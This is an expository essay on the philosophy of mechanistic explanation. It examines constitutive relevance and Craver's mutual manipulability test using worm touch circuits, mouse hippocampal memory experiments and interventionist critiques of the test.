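# Constitutive relevance in brains and neural networks

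## Which parts of a system explain what it does

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and backs up when something touches it gently on the head. A biologist who explains this behaviour names only some of the worm's parts. The explanation includes the neuron ALML, a touch receptor in the front half of the body, but not the neuron AWC, which senses chemicals. Philosophers of science call the relation between ALML's activity and the backing up *constitutive relevance*, or constitution for short. A part's activity is constitutively relevant to what a whole system does when that activity belongs to the mechanism responsible for the behaviour. Philosophers have disagreed about what this relation is, and about how an experiment could reveal it, since Carl Craver proposed a test for it in the 2000s.

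A part can be inside the worm, and even connect directly to the right neurons, without helping to explain what the worm does. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, traced the worm's wiring in electron micrographs and used a laser to kill the precursors of selected cells to see how the grown animals behaved. The pathways they found for touch-induced movement contain six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (neurons that link other neurons) and 69 motor neurons. But the touch receptors also form synapses with many cells that probably have no part in producing movement. Even a complete wiring diagram therefore doesn't show which of the connected cells explain why the worm reverses when touched.

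### Mechanisms, phenomena and levels

In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), Wesley Salmon distinguished two ways to explain an event by its place among causes. An *etiological* explanation describes the earlier causes of the event, while a *constitutive* explanation describes what makes it up. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, apply the distinction to the worm. They count its evolution and its development from an egg as etiological, and the neurons and muscles at work during the reversal as constitutive. Both kinds of explanation need a way to tell what is relevant. Salmon said little about how to do this for constitutive explanations, and philosophers mostly neglected the question until they began to study mechanisms in biology and neuroscience.

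A *mechanism*, as Craver and colleagues define it, is a collection of entities that act and interact in an organised way and are thereby responsible for some *phenomenon*, here the worm's reversal when touched. Its *components* are the entities that contribute to the phenomenon, together with what they do. A touch on the head opens channels in the touch neurons, which turn the mechanical stimulus into an electrical signal. Other neurons pass the signal on to motor neurons, which make muscles contract. Philosophers write ψ (psi) for the behaviour of the whole, X for a part and φ (phi) for what the part does. In the worm, ψ is the entire process of reversing when touched, X might be the neuron ALML, and φ its firing. The touch is the start condition of ψ, written ψin, and the backward movement is its end condition, ψout.

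A mechanism is always a mechanism for a particular phenomenon, so a worm has no single mechanism. We can list the parts of a stopped clock only because we think of it as running and ask which pieces would contribute to that. Similarly, a worm's neuron can be part of the mechanism for one behavior but not another. Pidde, Porta-de-la-Riva and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanosensory encoding of surface mechanics optimizes locomotion*, found that the worm's touch neurons also respond to the forces between its crawling body and the ground, and that silencing these neurons with light slows the worm down. One of the six, PVM, appears to help the worm sense how soft the ground is, although earlier work had found that killing PVM hardly changes the response to touch. PVM may well be a component of the mechanism for crawling but not of the one for escape from touch.

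The word *level* has a narrow meaning in this literature. A component's activity is at a lower level than a phenomenon only in the sense that it is relevant to that phenomenon. ALML's firing is one level below the reversal, and the flow of ions that makes ALML fire is below the firing. Size does not determine level. A gut cell is much smaller than the worm, but if it contributes nothing to the reversal, it has no place at any level of that mechanism. A mechanism also doesn't have to fill exactly one body or one cell. Signalling across a synapse takes two cells, and the scattering of light that makes the sky blue is not the activity of any single object.

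### Why a part cannot cause its whole

Constitution is not ordinary causation, even though it is natural to say that ALML *makes* the worm reverse. To explain the difference, we need some terms from the theory of causation.

A *variable* is anything that can take different values. Whether the worm moves backwards is a variable with two values, yes and no. The philosopher James Woodward (2003) proposed that one variable is causally relevant to another if someone could change the second by an *ideal intervention* on the first. An ideal intervention is a change to the first variable that can affect the second only through the first. For example, turning a barometer's needle by hand is an ideal intervention with respect to the weather. No storm follows, so the needle does not cause storms. The needle's movements and storms still go together because they have a *common cause*, a fall in air pressure.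 The restriction to ideal interventions excludes cases where a common cause changes both variables. If a fall in air pressure moved the needle, a storm might well follow, but the needle would play no part in causing it.

A whole *supervenes* on its parts when it cannot differ without some difference in them. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels, since nobody can change the picture without changing at least one pixel. The worm's reversal presumably supervenes on the organised activities of its parts. Supervenience alone does not tell us which parts matter, however. If the reversal supervenes on the touch circuit, it also supervenes on the touch circuit plus the gut, because the circuit still fixes the reversal when we add a part that contributes nothing.

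Craver and colleagues argue that ALML's firing cannot cause the reversal, if "the reversal" means the whole process ψ, because the firing is part of that process. They rely on a principle from the philosopher David Lewis (2000) that a cause and its effect must be distinct events, and that events that overlap are not distinct. In Lewis's example, saying a whole sentence does not cause the saying of its first half, because saying the first half is part of saying the whole sentence.

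The same argument applies to the worm, where ALML's firing and ψ cannot cause each other. The firing is part of ψ, so to cause ψ it would have to partly cause itself. Nor can ψ cause the firing, because ψ includes the firing and would not be the same process without it. Craver and colleagues give the smaller example of an electrical pulse in a single neuron. The pulse's rising phase causes the peak that follows, but it does not cause the whole pulse, because it is part of the pulse.

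Lewis's principle rules out causation only between a process and its own parts. ALML's firing can still cause later parts of the process, such as activity in the motor neurons and, at the end, the backward movement ψout. A whole behaviour can also cause things outside itself, as when a worm backs up and bumps into another worm. Much of the difficulty comes from the verb "reverse", which we use both for the whole process and for the movement that ends it.

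### Three experiments on one neuron

Neuroscientists nevertheless learn about components from experiments that closely resemble tests for causes. An *interlevel experiment* either changes a part and measures the whole, or engages the whole and measures a part. Craver and colleagues describe three on the worm. An experimenter can remove or silence ALML, touch the head, and see whether the worm still reverses. She can stimulate ALML without touching the worm and see whether it reverses. Or she can touch the head and record from ALML as the worm reverses. These cases are simplified, but biologists have carried out experiments much like all three.

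The first case is inhibition. The touch neurons sense force through a channel protein called MEC-4. Pidde and colleagues inserted into the gene for this protein a piece of RNA that destroys the gene's message, and worms with this insert did not respond to touch. The antibiotic tetracycline disables the insert, and worms given higher doses responded to touch more often. This is good evidence that the worms had been insensitive because they lacked MEC-4, not because of some accident of breeding.

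So the touch response depends on MEC-4, but inhibition by itself does not show how. A dead worm does not reverse either, and nobody would infer that everything a worm needs to stay alive is a component of the mechanism for reversing. The worms without MEC-4 were also sluggish, so they may have felt the touch but not moved. Pidde and colleagues reply convincingly that worms with mutations in MEC-4 and related genes move normally when something other than gentle touch provokes them, but this reply depends on a further experiment.

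In *Simultaneous optogenetic manipulation and calcium imaging in freely moving C. elegans*, Shipley, Clark and colleagues (2014) stimulated touch neurons in worms bred to carry a channel in those cells that opens under blue light. Software followed each worm as it crawled forwards and aimed the light at chosen cells for 2.7 seconds. Light on the ALM pair alone (ALML and its partner on the right, ALMR) made the worm reverse in 8 of 14 trials. Light on AVM, the third touch neuron in the front of the body, did so in 6 of 12, and light on all three in 9 of 13. Worms raised without a chemical that the channel requires reversed less often, so the light itself did not account for the reversals.

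These numbers also show why a negative result from inhibition is weak evidence that a neuron plays no part. If AVM alone can start a reversal, a worm that has lost only ALML may reverse as before because ALMR and AVM make up for the loss, even though ALML contributed to reversals when it was intact.

Stimulating neurons to produce a behaviour does not show whether a touch ever produces it by the same route. Husson, Liewald and colleagues (2012), in *Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks*, made worms reverse by shining light on the ASH neurons, which detect chemical repellents and touch to the nose. This result alone does not show whether ASH contributes to the response to a gentle touch further back. A close likeness between the natural and the artificial behaviour is some evidence of a shared route, although two routes can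 lead to the same movement. In *Temporal processing and context dependency in Caenorhabditis elegans response to mechanosensation*, light on all six touch neurons produced fast reversals and turns much like those that follow a tap on the worm's dish.

Recording experiments stimulate the animal and measure how its neurons respond. In *On-chip functional neuroimaging with mechanical stimulation in Caenorhabditis elegans larvae*, Cho, Oakland and colleagues (2018) loaded young worms into a channel a hundredth of a millimetre wide and pressed on the front of the body with a flexible membrane. The neurons they recorded contained a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises, a sign of activity. ALM responded to the press, and responded more when the press was stronger. AWC, the chemical sensor, did not respond. The experiment shows that touch activates ALM, but not that ALM is active while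 a worm backs up, because the narrow channel kept the worms almost still.

Even a recording from a freely moving worm wouldn't establish that a neuron contributes to the worm's behaviour, because a neuron can respond to touch without affecting what the worm does next. According to the review *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, for example, the neuron PVM responds to gentle touch on the rear of the body, but the worm's forward escape doesn't require PVM, and activity in PVM alone doesn't produce it. The touch seems to cause both PVM's activity and the escape, just as a fall in air pressure causes both the movement of a barometer's needle and the storm.

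Experimenters therefore combine methods, sometimes in the same animal. Husson and colleagues excited the touch neurons ALML, ALMR and AVM with blue light and, half a second after the pulse began, silenced the downstream interneurons with green light on the head, which weakened the worm's reversal. This showed that the response depends on those interneurons, which neither stimulating the touch neurons alone nor silencing the interneurons in a resting worm would have shown. Mutual manipulability, Craver's test from the 2000s, also relies on a combination, since a part counts as relevant if changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part.

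### Meaning, evidence and what makes it so

Suppose every experiment we could want supports ALML's relevance. The experimenters changed the neuron and saw a difference in the worm's behaviour, which for most pairs of variables would indicate that one causes the other. But by Lewis's principle, ALML's firing cannot cause the process it belongs to. So the experiments show either something other than causation, or causation between things other than the part and the whole.

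Craver and colleagues think that philosophers have made this problem harder by conflating three questions: what the word "component" means, what evidence is enough to show that something is a component, and what in the world makes it one. An answer to the second question need not answer the third. For example, litmus paper turning red is good evidence that a liquid is acidic, but it isn't what makes the liquid acidic.

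Two biologists could disagree about PVM over any of the three. One might apply "component" to every neuron that a touch activates, and the other only to neurons that help move the worm. They might mean the same thing by the word but disagree about the evidence, because one suspects that other neurons compensated for the loss of PVM. Or they might agree on the word and on every experimental result but disagree about what else must be true for PVM's activity to be part of the escape. More data would help resolve only the second disagreement.

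One view of what makes something a component is that constitution is a non-causal dependence of the whole on its parts. On this view, we should believe in constitution because it best explains why nobody can break the connection between the whole and its parts. *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, by Şerban and Holm, traces this view to papers by the philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016) and by Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini (2017). On the other view, which Craver and colleagues defend, ALML's firing belongs to the mechanism because the touch causes it and it in turn causes the backward movement.

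## 2001 to 2007: Craver's mutual manipulability test

Craver wanted a way to separate the working parts of a mechanism from everything else inside the system. He developed his answer in papers from 2001 onwards and stated it most fully in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). According to the book, a good constitutive explanation describes all the components relevant to a phenomenon, and only those. An explanation of the worm's reversal could fail by leaving out a touch neuron or by including a gut cell.

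Parts that seem to be involved are harder to deal with than the gut cell. A *correlate* changes when the phenomenon occurs but contributes nothing to it. PVM seems to be one when a touch makes the worm escape. A *sterile effect* is a correlate that the mechanism produces, such as the slight warmth of a neuron that has just fired. A *background condition* is something the behaviour requires that isn't part of its mechanism, such as a supply of oxygen.

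### The conditions of the test

Craver's mutual manipulability test (MM) concerns a system S that does ψ and an entity X that does φ. In the version that Craver and colleagues give, three conditions together are enough to establish that φ is constitutively relevant to ψ. X must be a part of S. In the circumstances that we want to explain, some change to φ must change ψ, and some change to ψ must change φ. Woodward's ideal interventions make the two conditions about change more precise:

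- CR1: when an ideal intervention sets φ to the value φ₁, ψ takes the value f(φ₁).
- CR2: when an ideal intervention sets ψ to the value ψ₁, φ takes the value g(ψ₁).

If φ is ALML's firing rate and ψ is the speed of the worm's reversal, the function f gives the reversal speed for each firing rate, and the function g gives the firing rate for each reversal speed.

Without the requirement that X be a part of S, the test would count far too many things as components. Two people in conversation can each change what the other says, but neither is a component of the other.

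CR2 is harder to picture than CR1 because nobody can change a whole behaviour directly. Craver answered in 2007 that an experimenter sets ψ by supplying the conditions under which the system regularly does it, for example by tapping the worm's head. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, object that if we combine MM with Woodward's theory, either no part is ever constitutively relevant or constitution is a kind of causation.

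### Spatial memory in mice

Craver's examples extend beyond simple reflexes. In *Interlevel experiments and multilevel mechanisms in the neuroscience of memory*, Craver (2002) discusses how animals find their way around new places. The leading explanation links the behaviour of the whole animal to the hippocampus, a brain region, and to its cells and their molecules. Craver argues that experiments that cross these levels in different ways reinforce one another.

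One of the molecules is the NMDA receptor, a channel in the receiving neuron's membrane. It opens only if the sending neuron releases the transmitter glutamate while the receiving neuron is already electrically active. Calcium then flows into the receiving neuron and starts a series of reactions that can strengthen the synapse, the connection between the two cells. Neuroscientists call a lasting increase in this strength *long-term potentiation*, or LTP. Many have proposed that animals store memories by changing their synapses in this way.

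Drugs that block NMDA receptors had already made rats worse at learning locations, but the drugs also reached areas outside the hippocampus. Mice with the receptor gene deleted in every cell died around birth, too early to test their learning. Tsien, Huerta and Tonegawa (1996), in *The Essential Role of Hippocampal CA1 NMDA Receptor–Dependent Synaptic Plasticity*, tried to delete the gene only in the main excitatory cells of CA1, one area of the hippocampus. They placed a marker on each side of an essential stretch of the gene and crossed these mice with others that, as far as they could tell, made a cutting enzyme only in those CA1 cells. The enzyme removed the DNA between the markers, probably in the third week after birth, after CA1 had taken shape.

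In brain slices from normal mice, a one-second burst of stimulation left the connections onto CA1 cells 57 to 78 per cent stronger 45 minutes later, depending on the group. The same burst produced no lasting change in slices from the knockout mice, which lacked the gene in CA1. A shorter burst still produced LTP in the knockout mice's dentate gyrus, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus.

Tsien and colleagues then trained 11 knockout mice and 37 control mice to find a platform hidden just below the surface of a pool of cloudy water. The mice could work out where it was from drawings on a curtain around the pool. Over 12 days, the knockout mice improved from about 50 seconds per trial to 28, but remained slower than the controls. To see what the mice had learned, the experimenters removed the platform and let each mouse swim for a minute. A mouse that didn't know where the platform had been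 would spend about 15 seconds in each quarter of the pool. After 12 days of training, the control groups averaged 21 to 27 seconds in the correct quarter, while the knockout mice stayed near 15. The knockout mice may have improved by learning something simpler, such as how far the platform was from the wall.

This is bottom-up evidence of the kind that CR1 requires, since changing a part changed what the whole animal could do. It is also better than most evidence from inhibition, because a second task checked for more general impairments. In that task, a black rectangle on the wall marked the position of the platform, and the knockout mice ended up as fast as the controls. The deletion had evidently not left them in generally poor health or unable to swim, see the wall or learn to escape.

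The top-down evidence comes from a companion paper. Many cells in CA1 are *place cells*, which fire mainly when the animal is in a certain part of its surroundings, the cell's *place field*. McHugh, Blum and colleagues (1996), in *Impaired Hippocampal Representation of Space in CA1-Specific NMDAR1 Knockout Mice*, implanted electrodes in five knockout mice and five controls and recorded from CA1 while the animals explored. In the controls, the firing of 56 of 112 excitatory cells depended significantly on the mouse's location. The experimenters had the whole animal move around a space and detected what some of its parts did, as CR2 requires.

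The same paper also contains bottom-up evidence, because it compares these cells with those of the knockout mice. In the knockout mice, 74 of 198 cells still had place-related firing, but their fields were about a third larger. Pairs of control cells with overlapping fields tended to fire together when the mouse was in the shared region, whereas such pairs fired independently in the knockout mice. McHugh and colleagues also estimated each animal's position from many cells at once, and their errors were larger for the knockout mice. In this comparison, the deleted receptor is the part, and the map of space that the CA1 cells jointly provide is the whole.

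The two papers do not show that any single part meets both conditions, though. The bottom-up result in the pool concerns NMDA receptors, whereas the top-down result concerns the firing of CA1 cells. Nobody recorded receptors opening as a mouse learned where the platform was, and the mice in the recording study were exploring tracks and an open area, not looking for a platform. McHugh and colleagues propose that the uncorrelated firing explains why the knockout mice navigate badly. This would connect the two results, but neither paper tests it directly. The case for the hippocampus as a whole is more complete, since damage to it impairs rodents on spatial tasks and its cells respond when the animals explore.

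Later work has also weakened the bottom-up result. The review *Can N-Methyl-D-Aspartate Receptor Hypofunction in Schizophrenia Be Localized to an Individual Cell Type?* reports a later finding that the mouse line which supplied the cutting enzyme makes it in most excitatory cells of the hippocampus and neocortex, so the deletion may have extended far beyond CA1. It also reports that rats on drugs that block NMDA receptors can learn the pool task if they have practised without the drug first. *Hippocampal NMDA receptors are important for behavioural inhibition* goes further, arguing that these receptors matter for holding back responses and not for encoding associative spatial memories.

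Newer evidence supports the other side. In *Cell-autonomous GABAARs are essential for NMDAR-mediated synaptic transmission, LTP, and spatial memory*, mice whose CA1 neurons lacked receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA lost LTP that depends on NMDA receptors and had impaired spatial memory. But removing GABA receptors presumably changes more about a neuron than its capacity for LTP. The dispute is partly about which ψ the experiments affect. If the receptors help a mouse hold back a wrong response, they could be components of the mechanism for finding the platform but not of the mechanism for remembering where it is.

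### Blood flow and heartbeats

MM requires both conditions because either one can hold for a part that does not belong to the mechanism. For example, when someone performs a mental task, blood flow increases in the active brain regions, so the top-down condition holds. But Craver argues that the person could still do the task if we prevented this increase. Since the bottom-up condition fails, he excludes the change in blood flow from the mechanism, even though it is useful for locating active neurons.

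A heartbeat gives the opposite pattern. In word-stem completion, a person sees the first letters of a word, such as "mot", and supplies a whole word, such as "motor". Stopping her heart would stop her from completing the word, so the bottom-up condition holds. But her heart need not beat any differently when she starts the task. If it doesn't, the top-down condition fails, and we can treat the heartbeat as a background condition.

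The second verdict is open to doubt. If the task makes her nervous, her heart may speed up, and then both conditions seem to hold. To exclude the heartbeat from the mechanism, we would have to explain why this change does not count, perhaps because it is part of being nervous and not part of completing words. MM has no rule for making that distinction, beyond its reference to the circumstances we want to explain.

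### A sufficient condition or a definition

Philosophers have disagreed about how strong a claim Craver was making. Write R for "φ is constitutively relevant to ψ", B for bottom-up manipulability (some change to φ changes ψ) and T for top-down manipulability (some change to ψ changes φ). For a part X of S, Craver's explicit statement in 2007 comes to this:

- If B and T, then R.
- If neither B nor T, then not R.

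This leaves the cases in which only one of B and T holds undecided. Many critics have instead read MM as a full definition, on which φ is relevant if and only if both B and T hold. The blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* likewise presents the test as Craver's account of what it *is* to be a working component. The two readings differ only in the mixed cases:

| B | T | Craver's explicit statement | MM as a definition | Example |
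|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | relevant | relevant | the hippocampus in a mouse's navigation |
| yes | no | undecided | irrelevant | the heartbeat in word-stem completion |
| no | yes | undecided | irrelevant | blood flow in a mental task |
| no | no | irrelevant | irrelevant | a gut cell in the worm's reversal |

Craver and colleagues say the critics misplaced a "not". The definition would require the rule "if not both B and T, then not R", but Craver wrote only that a part is irrelevant if B and T *both* fail. They add that the book repeatedly describes MM as a sufficient condition and gives counterexamples to show that it isn't necessary.

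Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that Craver's rule for irrelevance does yield a necessary condition. If a part is irrelevant when B and T both fail for it, then every relevant part must satisfy at least one of them. This is correct, but it doesn't turn MM into a definition, because parts in the mixed cases meet the necessary condition (B or T) but not the sufficient one (B and T).

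Baumgartner and Casini have a better argument, based on how Craver uses the test. He excludes blood flow because it fails the bottom-up condition, even though it passes the top-down one and his explicit statement leaves such cases undecided. They also point out that he wants to identify the boundaries of mechanisms and judge whether an explanation mentions only relevant parts. A merely sufficient condition for relevance can show that a part belongs in an explanation, but not that a scientist was wrong to include one.

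So Craver and colleagues seem to interpret the 2007 statement correctly, but the critics also seem right that Craver needed more than that statement. Adding a rule that a part is irrelevant whenever B fails would not help, because the rule would wrongly exclude ALML if other touch neurons made up for its loss. The blood-flow verdict may well be correct, but it needs further support, such as evidence that nothing else compensates when the increase in blood flow is prevented.

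### What a whole does to its parts

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, argue that talk of *top-down causation*, in which a whole acts on its own parts, makes sense only as shorthand for two relations together. One is ordinary causation between things at the same level, and the other is constitution. They call the combination a *mechanistically mediated effect*. Their analysis applies to the top-down half of MM, which is easily described as top-down causation.

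In their main example, a man called Hal starts a game of tennis, and his cells begin to use more glucose. Playing tennis partly consists of nerve signals reaching his muscles. These signals make the muscle cells contract, which uses up ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy, and produces ADP. The extra ADP allows the reactions that break down glucose to go ahead, so his cells use more glucose. Although Hal's playing seems to change what his cells do, every cause in this example acts between parts of Hal. The only relation that crosses levels is between playing tennis and the nerve and muscle activity that partly makes it up.

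The analysis also applies from the bottom up. Craver and Bechtel discuss a general who dies of a heart attack. Her heart stops delivering oxygen, and her other organs cease to function. Her death consists in her organs having ceased to function, so it is not a further effect. A virus that kills a general, however, does cause her death, and this is not puzzling, because a small thing can cause a change in a large one when neither is part of the other.

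Besides Lewis's principle that causes and effects must be distinct, Craver and Bechtel give an argument from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If a part's having some property caused the whole's behaviour at a given moment, and that behaviour caused the part to have the property at the same moment, neither could occur until the other already had. Even if influence takes time to pass between levels, which would avoid the circle, causation usually runs one way, whereas parts and wholes seem to depend on each other in both directions. A virus produces spots, for example, but changing the spots does not change the infection. Craver and Bechtel admit that none of this is decisive, since someone could adopt a looser notion of cause, but they think constitution explains this two-way dependence better. A whole consists of the organised activities of its parts, so any change in the whole is also a change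 in at least some of them.

This account helps explain why passing the top-down condition is weak evidence that a part is a component. Doing a mental task partly consists of certain neurons firing, and their firing increases blood flow to the region. The task therefore changes blood flow the way tennis changes Hal's use of glucose, through one constitutive relation followed by a series of ordinary causes. Such a series can lead to a sterile effect as easily as to a working part. Craver and Bechtel therefore treat conclusions from brain imaging as provisional until scientists find that the parts are deeply integrated into the system.

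## 2012 to 2016: Why the test seemed incoherent

Craver used the idea of an ideal intervention, taken from Woodward's theory of causation, to spell out the relation MM detects, but he and other mechanists hold that this relation is not causal. Between 2012 and 2016, several philosophers argued that this makes MM inconsistent. Krickel summarises the charge in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*.

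### Leuridan's three problems

In 2012, the philosopher Bert Leuridan raised three problems for MM. The first follows from Woodward's theory, on which one variable causes another if an ideal intervention on the first would change the second. If ALML passes MM, an ideal intervention on its firing changes the worm's reversal, and an ideal intervention on the reversal changes the firing. By Woodward's theory, each causes the other. Craver defines an ideal intervention slightly differently from Woodward, but Baumgartner and Gebharter credit Leuridan with showing that whatever meets Craver's definition also meets Woodward's.

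Leuridan accepted the result and concluded that causal relevance, broadly understood, has two varieties, one within a level and one between levels. This removes the inconsistency but implies that every mechanism contains causal loops. Causal loops can be ordinary, as when a thermostat and the temperature of a room affect each other in turn, but in Leuridan's loops a whole and one of its parts would affect each other with no delay. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that this would be unusual for causes, and most mechanists have continued to treat constitution as non-causal.

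The second problem concerns MM's requirement that X be a part of S. The natural reading is that X is located inside S. Leuridan's counterexample is endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another. Some of an aphid's cells contain bacteria that make nutrients missing from its diet of plant sap. Killing the bacteria stunts the aphid, and starving the aphid presumably affects the bacteria. If being inside the aphid is enough to be part of it, then under MM the bacteria are components in the mechanism of the aphid's growth. But they could also be separate organisms that affect the aphid and are affected by it.

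Some cases of endosymbiosis are not clear counterexamples. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that once lived inside other cells, and biologists now count them as parts of the cell. But we cannot tell from location alone whether an organism living inside another is part of it. *Individuating Part-Whole Relations in the Biological World* (Kaiser 2018) adds a second criterion for biological parts, compositional relevance. Such a criterion may exclude some organisms that only live inside another, but it could also make MM circular. If we must know what a thing contributes to ψ before we can call it a part, we cannot use its status as a part to find out whether it contributes to ψ.

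Leuridan's third problem is that experiments do not settle whether a relationship is constitutive or causal. If changing either of two variables changes the other, the variables might describe a part and its whole, or two separate things that cause each other. Leuridan suggests checking whether one thing is part of the other and whether the changes are simultaneous, but he admits that both checks are fallible. Checking for parthood depends on a satisfactory account of what parthood is, and checking for simultaneity depends on good instruments, because a slow recording could make a quick exchange of causes and effects look simultaneous.

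### Romero's inconsistent triad

Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, presents the conflict as one between three claims:

- Woodward's theory of causation is correct.
- MM is correct about constitutive relevance.
- Causation between levels is incoherent.

The first two together imply that a component and its phenomenon cause each other, which the third rules out. Romero argues that the conflict is only apparent, because interlevel experiments are better understood as *fat-handed* interventions. A fat-handed intervention changes two or more variables at once, by separate routes. For example, a drug might lower a patient's blood pressure and also make her drowsy by acting on her brain, but neither effect causes the other. Similarly, a touch on the worm's head could change both ψ and ALML's firing without either causing the other.

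Romero can therefore keep Woodward's theory and still deny that wholes and parts cause each other, but he has to give up the claim that MM's experiments are ideal interventions. He does not think this refutes MM. In the comments on the Brains blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, he says he objects to one way of formalising the test, and that a weaker notion of intervention might preserve what is right about it.

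### No ideal intervention on a whole

Baumgartner and Gebharter try to prove that the ideal interventions MM requires cannot exist. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding is ψ. Cells in the joints of the leaves release potassium ions (φ₁), the water pressure in these cells drops (φ₂), and the tissue collapses (φ₃). An experimenter might change ψ from the top down by touching the plant, and φ₁ from the bottom up by applying a drug that blocks the potassium channels.

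The argument has five premises, of which the last two are simplified here:

1. *Supervenience.* ψ cannot change unless at least one of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ changes.
2. *Non-causality.* ψ does not cause any of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, and none of them causes ψ.
3. *MM.* If φ₁ is constitutively relevant to ψ, then some ideal intervention on ψ with respect to φ₁ changes both ψ and φ₁.
4. *Causation.* One variable causes another if and only if an ideal intervention on the first could change the second, with variables off the path between them held fixed.
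5. *Ideal interventions.* I is an ideal intervention on ψ with respect to φ₁ only if I causes ψ and every causal path from I to φ₁ goes through ψ.

Suppose that φ₁ is constitutively relevant to ψ, and let I be the ideal intervention that MM requires, perhaps a touch. I causes ψ, by the fifth premise. By the first, whenever I changes ψ it also changes at least one part. The fourth premise then makes I a cause of that part's activity as well. If the part is φ₁, the three variables can be connected in three ways:

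| Causal structure | Are ψ and φ₁ causally unrelated? | Does every path from I to φ₁ go through ψ? |
|---|---|---|
| I → ψ → φ₁ | no | yes |
| I → φ₁ → ψ | no | no |
| ψ ← I → φ₁ | yes | no |

MM needs a structure with "yes" in both columns, and none of the three has it. In the first, the touch makes the leaves fold and the folding makes the cells release potassium, so a whole causes its part. In the second, the potassium release causes the folding, so a part causes its whole. The second premise excludes both. In the third, the touch is a common cause of the folding and the potassium release. This structure is compatible with non-causality, but the touch reaches φ₁ by a path that bypasses ψ, so it is not an ideal intervention on ψ with respect to φ₁.

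The touch might instead change ψ and some other part, but not φ₁. It could then be an ideal intervention on ψ with respect to φ₁, but without a change in φ₁ it would give no evidence that φ₁ is relevant. The same reasoning applies to any other plant, animal or intervention. As long as a whole supervenes on its parts and is not causally related to them, the top-down condition CR2 cannot hold.

How bad this is for Craver depends on how we read MM. If MM is a definition, as Baumgartner and Gebharter believe, then no part of anything is constitutively relevant to what the whole does. If MM is only a sufficient condition, as Craver and colleagues say, some parts may still be relevant, but MM can never show that they are. One participant in the blog discussion says that a sufficient condition that nothing can satisfy is vacuous.

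The conclusion also follows from parthood, without any appeal to supervenience. In the blog post, Gualtiero Piccinini describes, and then rejects, the objection that nobody can manipulate the two variables independently because one is part of the other. An experimenter who changes ALML's firing has already changed the worm's reversal, because the firing is part of it. If an ideal intervention must change one variable by way of a separate one, no ideal intervention is possible between ψ and φ in either direction.

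The parthood version also avoids the question of what ψ supervenes on, because it requires only that ψ contains φ. As the supervenience base, Craver sometimes mentions the behaviour of the organised components and sometimes their organised activities, which could include the causal connections between them. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that the components' behaviour is enough, because on Woodward's theory the causal connections cannot change without a difference in how the variables behave under interventions.

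### Woodward's exemption for supervening variables

Woodward had already noticed that his theory gave odd results when some variables depend on others non-causally. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, which he circulated in 2011 and published in 2015, proposes a change to the theory based on a condition he calls *independent fixability*. A set of variables meets this condition if it is possible in principle to set each variable to any of its values, whatever values the others have.

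We can imagine setting the points scored by each player in a basketball team independently of one another, but if they add up to 70, the team's total cannot be 80. It is therefore impossible in principle to change the total while holding every player's points fixed. Woodward concludes that an intervention on a variable need not hold fixed the things on which that variable supervenes.

Baumgartner and Gebharter turn this suggestion into new definitions. An intervention on ψ with respect to φ₁ may now reach φ₁ by a separate path, as long as that path goes through something on which ψ supervenes. A test of whether ψ causes φ₁ also no longer has to hold fixed the variables on which ψ supervenes. Under these definitions, the touch on the mimosa counts as an intervention on ψ with respect to φ₁ even though it is a common cause of both, and MM's top-down condition can hold.

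But if an allowed intervention on ψ changes φ₁, the amended theory implies that ψ causes φ₁. Mechanists say that ψ does not cause φ₁, so combining the amended theory with MM now leads to a contradiction. Baumgartner and Gebharter acknowledge that Woodward did not state the new definition of causation and that they reconstructed it from his remarks.

Woodward could try to block the contradiction by applying independent fixability to causal claims themselves, so that two variables can be cause and effect only if we can set them independently. This rules out causation between a whole and the complete set of its parts, but it is less clear that it does so for a whole and a single part. If ψ has only the values "reverses" and "does not reverse", a worm may reverse while ALML is silent, because other touch neurons trigger the reversal, or fail to reverse while ALML fires, because its muscles are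 paralysed. All four combinations seem possible, so we need a further reason, such as parthood, to deny that ψ and ALML's firing are cause and effect.

Woodward later defended a form of top-down causation, although he too rejects the idea that a whole causally affects its own parts. According to Amin's *The Philosopher's Error*, Woodward argued in 2021 that cause and effect must be distinct *variables*, even if one of the entities they describe is part of the other. For example, ion channels are parts of a neuron's membrane, but they open or close in response to the voltage across the whole membrane, after a very short delay. Here a property of a large thing affects what a small thing inside it does. This does not show that a process can cause one of its own stages, because the voltage at one moment does not contain the channel's opening a moment later, whereas ψ contains the activities of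 its components.

Baumgartner and Gebharter remove the contradiction by adding time to the definition of causation. In their definition, X causes Y only if intervening on X at one time can change Y at a strictly later time. They hold that changes in a whole always overlap in time with changes in its constituents. If so, neither can cause the other, and MM, supervenience and the non-causal view of constitution are consistent.

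This repair depends on taking ψ to be the entire process. The mimosa's cells release potassium before the tissue collapses, so if ψ were only the visible movement of the leaves at the end, the release could come entirely before ψ and count as one of its causes. If ψ is everything from the touch to the folded leaf, the release overlaps with it, but then it is hard to say when an experimenter changes ψ. Baumgartner and Gebharter represent the whole process by one variable, which hides the difference between its beginning and its end.

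### Consistent, but without evidence

Baumgartner and Gebharter think consistency is not enough, because scientists are supposed to be able to discover components by manipulating wholes and parts. On the repaired theory, every intervention that satisfies MM is a common cause of ψ and φ, and that common cause already explains why they change together.

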